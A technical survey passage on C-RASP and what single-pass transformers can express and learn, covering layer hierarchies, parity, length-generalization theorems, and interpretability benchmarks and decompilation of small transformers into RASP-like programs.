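Counting suits attention because a head that attends equally to all positions so far computes the fraction of them that meet a condition. Two such fractions at the same position have the same denominator, so comparing them is the same as comparing the counts.

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, turned this correspondence into an exact equivalence. Their transformers use causal softmax attention, a BOS token and no position embeddings. They round all numbers to a fixed precision, except the sums inside attention. Without this exception, attention weights spread over a long enough input would all round to zero. A C-RASP program of depth *k* can recognize a language if and only if a transformer of this kind with *k* layers can.

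The equivalence makes it possible to prove that a task needs at least a certain number of layers, whereas compiling a RASP program gives only an upper bound on that number. A C-RASP program also gives an estimate of the width needed. According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), twice the number of variables in the program, plus a constant, is enough.

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang proved that each added layer increases a transformer's expressive power. Their test languages contain strings made of alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a, so "aabaaa" has three blocks. A transformer with *k* layers can recognize strings with exactly *k* + 2 blocks but not strings with exactly *k* + 3.

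The proof treats a string as a path across a grid, with the number of a's on one axis and the number of b's on the other. Each innermost comparison in a program divides the grid along a straight line. A large enough grid contains a big region that none of the lines cross. For strings that differ only inside that region, the innermost comparisons give the same answers, so the proof can replace them with constants and remove one level of counting. Repeating this leaves a depth-1 program that would still have to detect the order of the blocks, which it cannot do.

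Trained networks with one to nine layers followed the prediction closely. They reached at least 95% accuracy on the largest number of blocks that the theorem allows for their depth, and between 22% and 77% with one more block. The ten-layer network reached only 62% on 12 blocks, even though the theorem allows 12 blocks at that depth.

### Where parity falls

C-RASP cannot express parity, as strings made up entirely of 1s show. On these strings, a symbol test has the same result at every position. If a condition's truth value never changes, its count either stays at zero or rises by one at each position. Sums and differences of such counts change at a constant rate, so the result of any comparison between them eventually stops changing. The same reasoning applies to conditions built from those comparisons. Every true/false value in the program therefore eventually stops changing, but parity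 changes with every additional 1.

If a program can tell odd positions from even ones, it can find the parity of a string of 1s from its length. Information about positions helps only in this special case, because once 0s appear among the 1s, position no longer determines how many 1s there are. Huang and colleagues prove that C-RASP cannot compute parity even when it can use repeating position patterns and look at nearby tokens.

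This is a limit on one class of transformers. Huang and colleagues point out that transformers can express parity under other assumptions.

### A theorem about length generalization

The main theorem of Huang and colleagues formalizes the RASP-L conjecture for an idealized learner. For each length *n*, the learner considers transformers with room for *n* tokens that match the target task exactly on every input of up to *n*/2 tokens. It then picks one whose complexity, as measured by a regularizer, is nearly minimal.

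The regularizer adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, and the size of the weights, but does not penalize width. It also includes a penalty, summed over all distances, on attention that depends only on position. This discourages links between positions too far apart to appear together in training.

The theorem concerns tasks that a single idealized transformer can perform at every length. This transformer may use positional information in only two ways. Its position embeddings may repeat with a fixed period, and its attention may favour certain distances, such as the previous token, up to a fixed maximum. For any such task, once *n* is large enough, every transformer the learner picks after fitting on inputs up to length *n*/2 is correct on all inputs up to length *n*. Conversely, if the learner succeeds in this way and the regularizer's score stays bounded, such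 an idealized transformer exists.

The proof works by elimination. Under these restrictions, a bounded score leaves only finitely many different algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some finite length, so the learner eventually rules out all the wrong ones. The guarantee covers every task with a C-RASP program, including tasks whose programs use repeating position patterns and nearby tokens.

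Huang and colleagues also developed a test for tasks outside the class. If an input of 2*N* tokens is split in half, what the idealized transformer computes in the second half depends on the first half only through a message whose length grows like log *N*, because attention can sort the earlier positions into a fixed number of groups and needs only a summary of each group. Copying an arbitrary string requires every symbol in it, so copying is outside the class, as is adding *n*-digit numbers.

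The same argument excludes Dyck-2. If the first half is all opening brackets of two kinds, the closing brackets in the second half must match them in reverse order, so the message would need *N* bits. The guarantee therefore does not cover the 2021 Dyck-k program for any k above 1. Weiss and colleagues reported high accuracy on Dyck-2, but they did not test longer inputs, so their result does not conflict with this.

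The theorem's learner differs greatly from ordinary training. It is given every input up to length *n*/2 and finds a nearly optimal solution, while real training uses a sample of inputs and gradient descent. Standard training also has no explicit penalty on position-based attention, although Huang and colleagues argue that standard initialization tends to keep such attention small in wide networks. The theorem does not prove that generalization from length *n*/2 to *n* must fail for tasks outside the class.

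### Testing the theorem's predictions

Huang and colleagues therefore tested the predictions on trained networks. They used eight algorithmic tasks, most of them similar to those of Zhou and colleagues, and 17 regular languages from an earlier benchmark. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and test inputs had 51–100 or 101–150. They compared networks with learned position embeddings, where each input started at a random offset, and networks without position embeddings.

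For 13 of the 17 languages, the researchers found a program in C-RASP with positional operations, and proved that none exists for the other four. Networks with position embeddings generalized on the 13 and failed on the four. Networks without them succeeded whenever a program needed no positional operations. One of the failures was a language that only requires finding the last symbol other than "e" and checking that it is "b". A finite automaton can do this with very little memory, and recurrent networks perform well across the benchmark, so the usual measures of a language's complexity did not predict the result.

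The algorithmic tasks followed the same pattern. For example, transformers copied sequences easily when no tokens repeated, but poorly when some did. The test set with the longest inputs gives the cleanest evidence, because the researchers chose their training settings partly by performance on lengths up to 100.

These results concern transformers that answer in a single pass. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved that softmax transformers can carry out any computation with chain of thought, a form of scratchpad, though for arbitrary inputs their proof requires relative position encodings. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) found that even with chain of thought, transformers with standard position encodings and a fixed vocabulary can solve only problems in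 TC⁰, a class solvable by fixed-depth circuits, if they must be guaranteed to generalize to longer inputs.

### How long must the training inputs be?

The theorem establishes that a sufficient training length exists but does not specify it. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, studied the required length for a learner that returns the simplest program consistent with all strings up to a given length. No learner can guarantee success with shorter strings than this one needs, because if two programs agree on every training string, the data cannot determine which is correct. The required length is therefore the length by which any two different programs of limited complexity disagree on at least one string.

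For simple one-layer C-RASP programs on binary strings, Chen and colleagues found that this length grows at most with the square of *T*, the largest constant in the program. For a restricted set of two-layer programs with *K* heads, the bound is *T* raised to a power proportional to *K*. They also proved that a computable bound exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent. Given a bound, the algorithm can decide this by comparing the programs on all strings up to that length.

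*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) uses this link to show that C-RASP as a whole has no computable bound, even at depth 2. The proof relies on Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find a method for deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians have known for decades that no such method exists.

The proof converts each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts only strings encoding a solution, where the number of x's represents the value of x. Addition only requires comparing counts. For a product such as 2 × 3 = 6, the string has two x's, followed by three blocks of two z's, with one y for each block. Spacer symbols between the blocks let the program use differences between counts to check that each block is as long as the run of x's. An algorithm that could decide whether two programs are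 equivalent could determine whether the equation has a solution by comparing this program with one that rejects every string.

The training length that guarantees success for every program of a given size therefore grows faster than any computable function. This is the worst case, and an individual task may need only short strings. The result is compatible with the earlier two-layer bound because programs in Chen and colleagues' restricted set cannot include fixed offsets, as in "at most four more opening than closing brackets".

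A smaller fragment, C-RASP₊, does have a computable bound on the required length. Its programs can compare counts, or sums of counts, with fixed numbers but not with each other. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that it matches transformers that also round inside attention. The bound is exponential in the size of the program, and no better bound is possible. For example, a program that accepts only the string of exactly one million a's needs just 20 binary digits to write the number, but the string is a million symbols long.

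*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* shows that any two different programs in C-RASP₊, or in depth-1 C-RASP, disagree on some string that has a short description using repetition, such as "a, a million times". The length of this description is polynomial in the size of the programs, so a learner needs at most exponentially many examples. The previous bound was doubly exponential.

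The paper applies this to bounded parity, the task of recognizing strings with an even number of a's, but no more than 2*k* of them. For any fixed *k*, a C-RASP program can list the allowed counts, so the theory predicts eventual length generalization, yet transformers struggle even at moderate *k*. The paper proposes program size as the explanation. The list grows in proportion to *k*, and the paper proves that neither fragment has a much shorter program. For the threshold task of checking for more than *k* a's, the program only has to contain the number *k*, which takes about log *k* digits. The bound on the number of examples is therefore exponential in *k* for bounded parity but polynomial for the threshold task.

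In experiments with *k* from 2 to 64, accuracy on the threshold task stayed at or above 93.8% on inputs two to three times the maximum training length. Accuracy on bounded parity fell from nearly perfect at *k* = 2 to 84.2% at *k* = 8 and 74.2% at *k* = 64, where guessing would give 50%. These results are consistent with the proposed explanation but do not establish it, because the exponential figure is only an upper bound on the data needed. From *k* = 16 onwards, the networks also made errors on inputs within the training range, so part of the difficulty is learning the task at all.

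## Looking inside models: compiled test cases and programs recovered from trained transformers

Training experiments and proofs don't show how a trained network reaches its answers. To find out, researchers have to examine its internals, and they have used RASP to help. They use Tracr to compile RASP programs into networks whose workings they already know, then test interpretability tools on those networks. They have also extracted RASP-like programs from networks trained in the ordinary way.

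### The problem of ground truth

Explanations of trained networks are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Many take the form of a circuit, a small set of heads, feed-forward layers and connections that performs one task. Researchers found the best-known circuits by hand, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) warn in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that these circuits probably include unnecessary connections and miss important ones. If a new tool's result differs from a hand-found circuit, the tool's result could therefore be the correct one.

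When a model is compiled from a program, researchers know what it computes and can check an interpretability method's results against the program. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr partly to make this possible. They compare developing such methods without a known answer to designing a microscope lens without ever trying it on a familiar object.

Conmy and colleagues included two Tracr models in their tests of ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC starts at a network's output and works back towards the input, testing one connection at a time. It replaces the value passing through the connection with the value from a corrupted input, one where the task does not arise. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. The remaining connections form the circuit.

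The Tracr models were `frac_prevs` and a program that reverses a sequence. ACDC performed poorly on both with corrupted inputs, but it recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold when it replaced values with zeros. Zeros may suit Tracr models because most of their weights and activations are already zero. In a trained network, however, a zero can be far from anything the network normally produces, which is one reason Conmy and colleagues prefer corrupted inputs.

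Two models are also too few for a proper comparison of tools. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 RASP programs with their compiled transformers, the largest of which has 2.7 million parameters. Thurnherr and Scheurer had hoped that language models would write the programs, but GPT-4-turbo got 57 of 101 test programs right, mostly the easy ones, although it solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. The two researchers wrote the missing programs by hand. The paper does not test any interpretability tools on the compiled transformers.

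### Compression and a change of encoding

Tracr gives every s-op its own dimensions in the residual stream. Trained networks instead appear to use superposition, storing more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing them. They froze the model's weights and added a single matrix that maps the residual stream to fewer dimensions. They then trained the matrix to make the compressed model match the original's output and its results after each layer.

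The `frac_prevs` model shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance. With 8 dimensions, the variables the task needs mostly kept their own dimensions. The compressed model dropped the letters other than x, which do not affect the answer, and stored the position embeddings in overlapping directions. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, did not preserve the task's variables in this way.

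The sorting model matched its original less closely after compression. Its accuracy was nearly perfect, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the gap to the variable that holds each token's target position. The original has a separate dimension for every possible position, while the compressed model seems to store the position as a single number.

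A compressed model that matches the compiled model's outputs may therefore use a different mechanism, even when training also penalizes differences at every layer. At a high level, it may still work as the program does, computing a target position and moving each token there. But Tracr's labels no longer describe exactly where and how the network stores that position, so they can't be used as ground truth for checking explanations of the compressed model.

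### InterpBench

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic networks while keeping the known mechanism. They match each head and feed-forward layer in a Tracr model with a counterpart in a new network, which also has spare heads with no assigned role. During training, they run both networks on one input but replace a component's output with the output it gives on a different input. The new network must respond to the swap as the Tracr model does. If they swap the output of a spare component, the answer must stay the same.

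The rule about spare components was necessary because without it, the networks gave correct answers but did some of the computation in components outside the intended circuit. With the rule, their weights were distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network. ACDC's results on them were also closer to its results on ordinary networks than its results on Tracr models were.

InterpBench contains 86 models, 85 based on Tracr circuits and one on a circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2. Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit discovery methods on the 16 main models. ACDC clearly outperformed Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components to keep. Conmy and colleagues had found no clear difference between the two when they tested them mostly on circuits found by hand. Edge attribution patching, a fast approximate method, did poorly, but a refined version that uses integrated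 gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

The special training may have influenced this ranking. Subnetwork Probing and basic attribution patching rely on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models and suggest that training the models to perfect scores on the swap tests could be the cause. They also acknowledge that the known circuits may not be entirely accurate, because setting components outside these circuits to zero affects the output, though they note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

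In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used the same training technique to study whether two networks share an algorithm, without first identifying the algorithm. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four programs sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They then trained 100 varied networks for each program.

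Their method creates variants of a network that keep its algorithm, then measures how well a linear transformation can convert one network's internal representations into another's. If two networks use the same algorithm, each should be about as similar to the other as to its own variants. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, was high for networks based on the same program, averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so comparing only their accuracy would have shown little about these differences.

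### What a test on compiled models can establish

Lindner and colleagues describe success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation" of a tool. Tracr stores variables in separate dimensions, so a tool may succeed only because the model is easy to read. Attention in RASP either selects a position or ignores it, whereas heads in trained transformers spread their weight unevenly. RASP programs also return definite values, while language models produce probabilities, and parts of their circuits make certain tokens more or less likely.

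A method's failure on Tracr models is harder to interpret. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that any method capable of interpreting trained transformers should also handle Tracr models, which implies that a method that fails on Tracr models can't interpret trained ones. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious, since a method might depend on properties that only real models have. Sparse autoencoders, which try to separate overlapping features, are a possible example. Gupta and colleagues did not evaluate them because the InterpBench models have too few features for a meaningful test.

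### From weights back to programs

Tracr can also supply training data for a decompiler, a system that recovers a program from a network's weights. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them, and trained a transformer to translate the weights back into code. On 1,000 new programs, the decompiler reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its outputs were functionally equivalent to the original. Exact matches rose to 30% when the decompiler received the correct preceding code at each step.

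This decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles. Thurnherr and Riesen also point out that Tracr's weights are mostly zeros arranged in a regular structure, unlike the dense weights that training produces.

Another approach is to train modified transformers designed for translation into symbolic form, for example by using discrete values inside the network. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) did this in *Learning Transformer Programs*, as did Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) in *Weights to Code*. The resulting programs describe the modified networks, so they do not establish what ordinary transformers learn.

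Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked with ordinary GPT-2-style transformers. They translated the whole network into a very long program, then removed everything that did not noticeably affect its behaviour.

### How D-RASP works

The target language, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), keeps `select`, `aggregate` and elementwise operations but uses softmax attention. A selector contains scores instead of true/false values, and `aggregate` turns the scores into weights. Programs start from two variables, `token` and `pos`. Each is a vector with a 1 in the entry for the current token or position and 0 elsewhere. A final operation, `project`, converts variables into scores for the next token.

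The translation works because the residual stream is a sum. At the input, the vector at position *i* is E*t*ᵢ + P*p*ᵢ, where *t*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ are the values of `token` and `pos`, and E and P are the embedding matrices. A head scores a pair of positions using a matrix M, which combines its query and key weights. Multiplying out the score gives four terms:

```
score(i, j) = (E tᵢ + P pᵢ)ᵀ M (E tⱼ + P pⱼ)

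            = tᵢᵀ (EᵀME) tⱼ      token to token
            + tᵢᵀ (EᵀMP) pⱼ      token to position
            + pᵢᵀ (PᵀME) tⱼ      position to token
            + pᵢᵀ (PᵀMP) pⱼ      position to position
```

Each term becomes a selector. The matrix EᵀME has a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary, so it shows directly how strongly each token attends to every other. In the original weights, the same information is spread over dimensions that usually have no meaning on their own.

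Later layers repeat this expansion for everything earlier layers produced. Every route through the network gets its own variable, so the program grows exponentially with depth. A network with one layer and four heads becomes 56 lines, and one with four layers of four heads each becomes 16,201,616 lines.

Layer normalization complicates the translation because it divides each vector by a quantity that depends on the input. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues replace that quantity with a learned constant, which makes the operation linear. They prove that if this replacement leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, the D-RASP program computes the same function as the network.

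To shorten the program, the method trains a gate for each connection. A closed gate replaces the information passing through it with a constant. The training objective penalizes open gates and changes in the output. The method first prunes connections between whole components, then individual routes, then individual query–key terms, so it never has to write out the full program. It also tries to split each feed-forward layer into simpler functions that each take a single input. Finally, it replaces learned matrices and functions with simple primitives from a library, such as "key equals query", wherever the program still behaves like the network after the replacement.

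Decompilation succeeds if the program and the network agree on at least 90% of test inputs. To agree on an input, their outputs must match at every position that the task scores. The program is compared with the network's own answers, so a program for a faulty network has to reproduce its mistakes.

### The recovered programs

The networks trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, for tasks and formal languages similar to those in the earlier length-generalization experiments. For copying a sequence without repeated tokens, the method recovered a program that amounts to the following, leaving out its rules for special tokens:

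```
s1       = select(key=pos, query=pos, "key == query - 1")
previous = aggregate(s1, token)
s2       = select(key=previous, query=token, "key == query")
next     = aggregate(s2, token)
output   = softmax(project(next))
```

This is the induction-head method that Zhou and colleagues had predicted for the task, and an automatic procedure found it in the weights. The first two lines record the preceding token at each position. The next two find the position whose recorded token matches the current one and copy the token at that position. An extra bias makes the network output the end marker when there is nothing left to copy.

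The method reduced the 16,201,616-line program for finding the most frequent token to three lines. These lines average the `token` vectors over the input, which gives each token's frequency, then use those frequencies as output scores and apply softmax. The method also reduced the 56-line program for the one-layer network to an equivalent three lines.

Some of the programs were surprising. For correctly nested brackets with a maximum depth of 4, the network compared the frequencies of opening and closing brackets, much as a hand-written program might. For maximum depths of 2 and 12, it gave the two kinds of bracket different attention weights, which made the rest of the program more complicated. The sorting network repeatedly found the smallest number larger than the one it had just written, whereas the 2021 RASP program counts how many items are smaller than each one. The two sorting programs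 aren't directly comparable, because the 2021 program returns the whole sorted sequence at once and the network writes one number at a time.

Some of these results are programs only in a loose sense. Library primitives replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the feed-forward operations in the published programs. The rest are learned matrices and functions that a person still has to interpret, for example from heatmaps or sample inputs. In the sorting program, neither the main selector nor the feed-forward step matched a primitive, though both were simple enough to understand.

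### Which networks could be decompiled

On eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one network generalized to lengths of 101–150, and the method decompiled a network for each of these tasks. It failed on the other three (parity, addition and copying with repeated symbols). At least one network generalized on 14 of the 17 formal languages, and the method decompiled a network for nine of these. It decompiled none for the other three languages.

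All five failures among generalizing networks occurred because a linear version of layer normalization changed the network's behaviour too much. One failure involved the language in which the last symbol other than 2 must be 0. C-RASP cannot express this language, yet the network was 100% accurate at every tested length. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues suggest that their random test strings were too easy to expose the network's weaknesses.

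They also trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of the eight algorithmic tasks, keeping the architecture fixed within each task:

| Task | Networks that generalized | Networks decompiled | Different programs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majority tasks | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
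| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying backwards, no repeated tokens | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs of tokens | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Generalization and successful decompilation are strongly linked here, with exceptions in both directions. The method decompiled two of the ten networks trained on the interleaved task, although none of the ten generalized, and it failed to decompile three networks that generalized when copying without repeated pairs.

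The compression study showed why agreement on outputs is weak evidence about mechanism, and the 90% criterion also measures outputs. D-RASP programs have a firmer basis than programs written only to give the same answers, because they start as a translation of the network's own weights. However, later steps refit some feed-forward functions and substitute primitives, and the main test of those changes is whether the output still matches. The evidence that the network performs a particular step is therefore strongest where pruning alone revealed it.

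### Does the test favour networks that generalize?

The decompiled program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, three times the training length. A network that fails beyond 50 tokens may behave too erratically there for any short program to reproduce, even if it follows a simple program on the lengths where it works.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues checked this with six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on training lengths. On lengths of 101–150, five scored 0% and the sixth scored 50.8%. When the program had to match the network only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, the method could decompile three of the six. For the other three, the match stayed close to zero once layer normalization was made linear. The researchers conclude that some networks rely on complex computations even where their answers are correct. They add that programs matched only on short inputs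 cannot explain why a network fails on longer ones.

The objection therefore holds for three of the six networks in this small sample. The original test reflected their behaviour outside the training range, and a program of some kind does describe them within it. The other three failures are informative, but they show only that this method found no program. A network could follow a short program and still depend on layer normalization in a way the method cannot handle. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it uncommon.

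### Language models

All the decompiled networks were small, with at most four layers, and each had learned a single task. They also used absolute position embeddings, which most current language models do not. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues doubt that a short RASP program could describe a whole language model, because its training data are so varied. They think language models might contain small programs for particular tasks, with induction heads a likely example, but they have not tested their method on a language model.

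Other methods provide some indirect evidence. Sun and Toneva applied their comparison to two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier research had found different circuits for this task in the two families. The scores averaged 0.13 between families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them, so models of different sizes in the same family seem to solve the task in similar ways. We can't tell from the scores how the models solve it or whether RASP could express their method.
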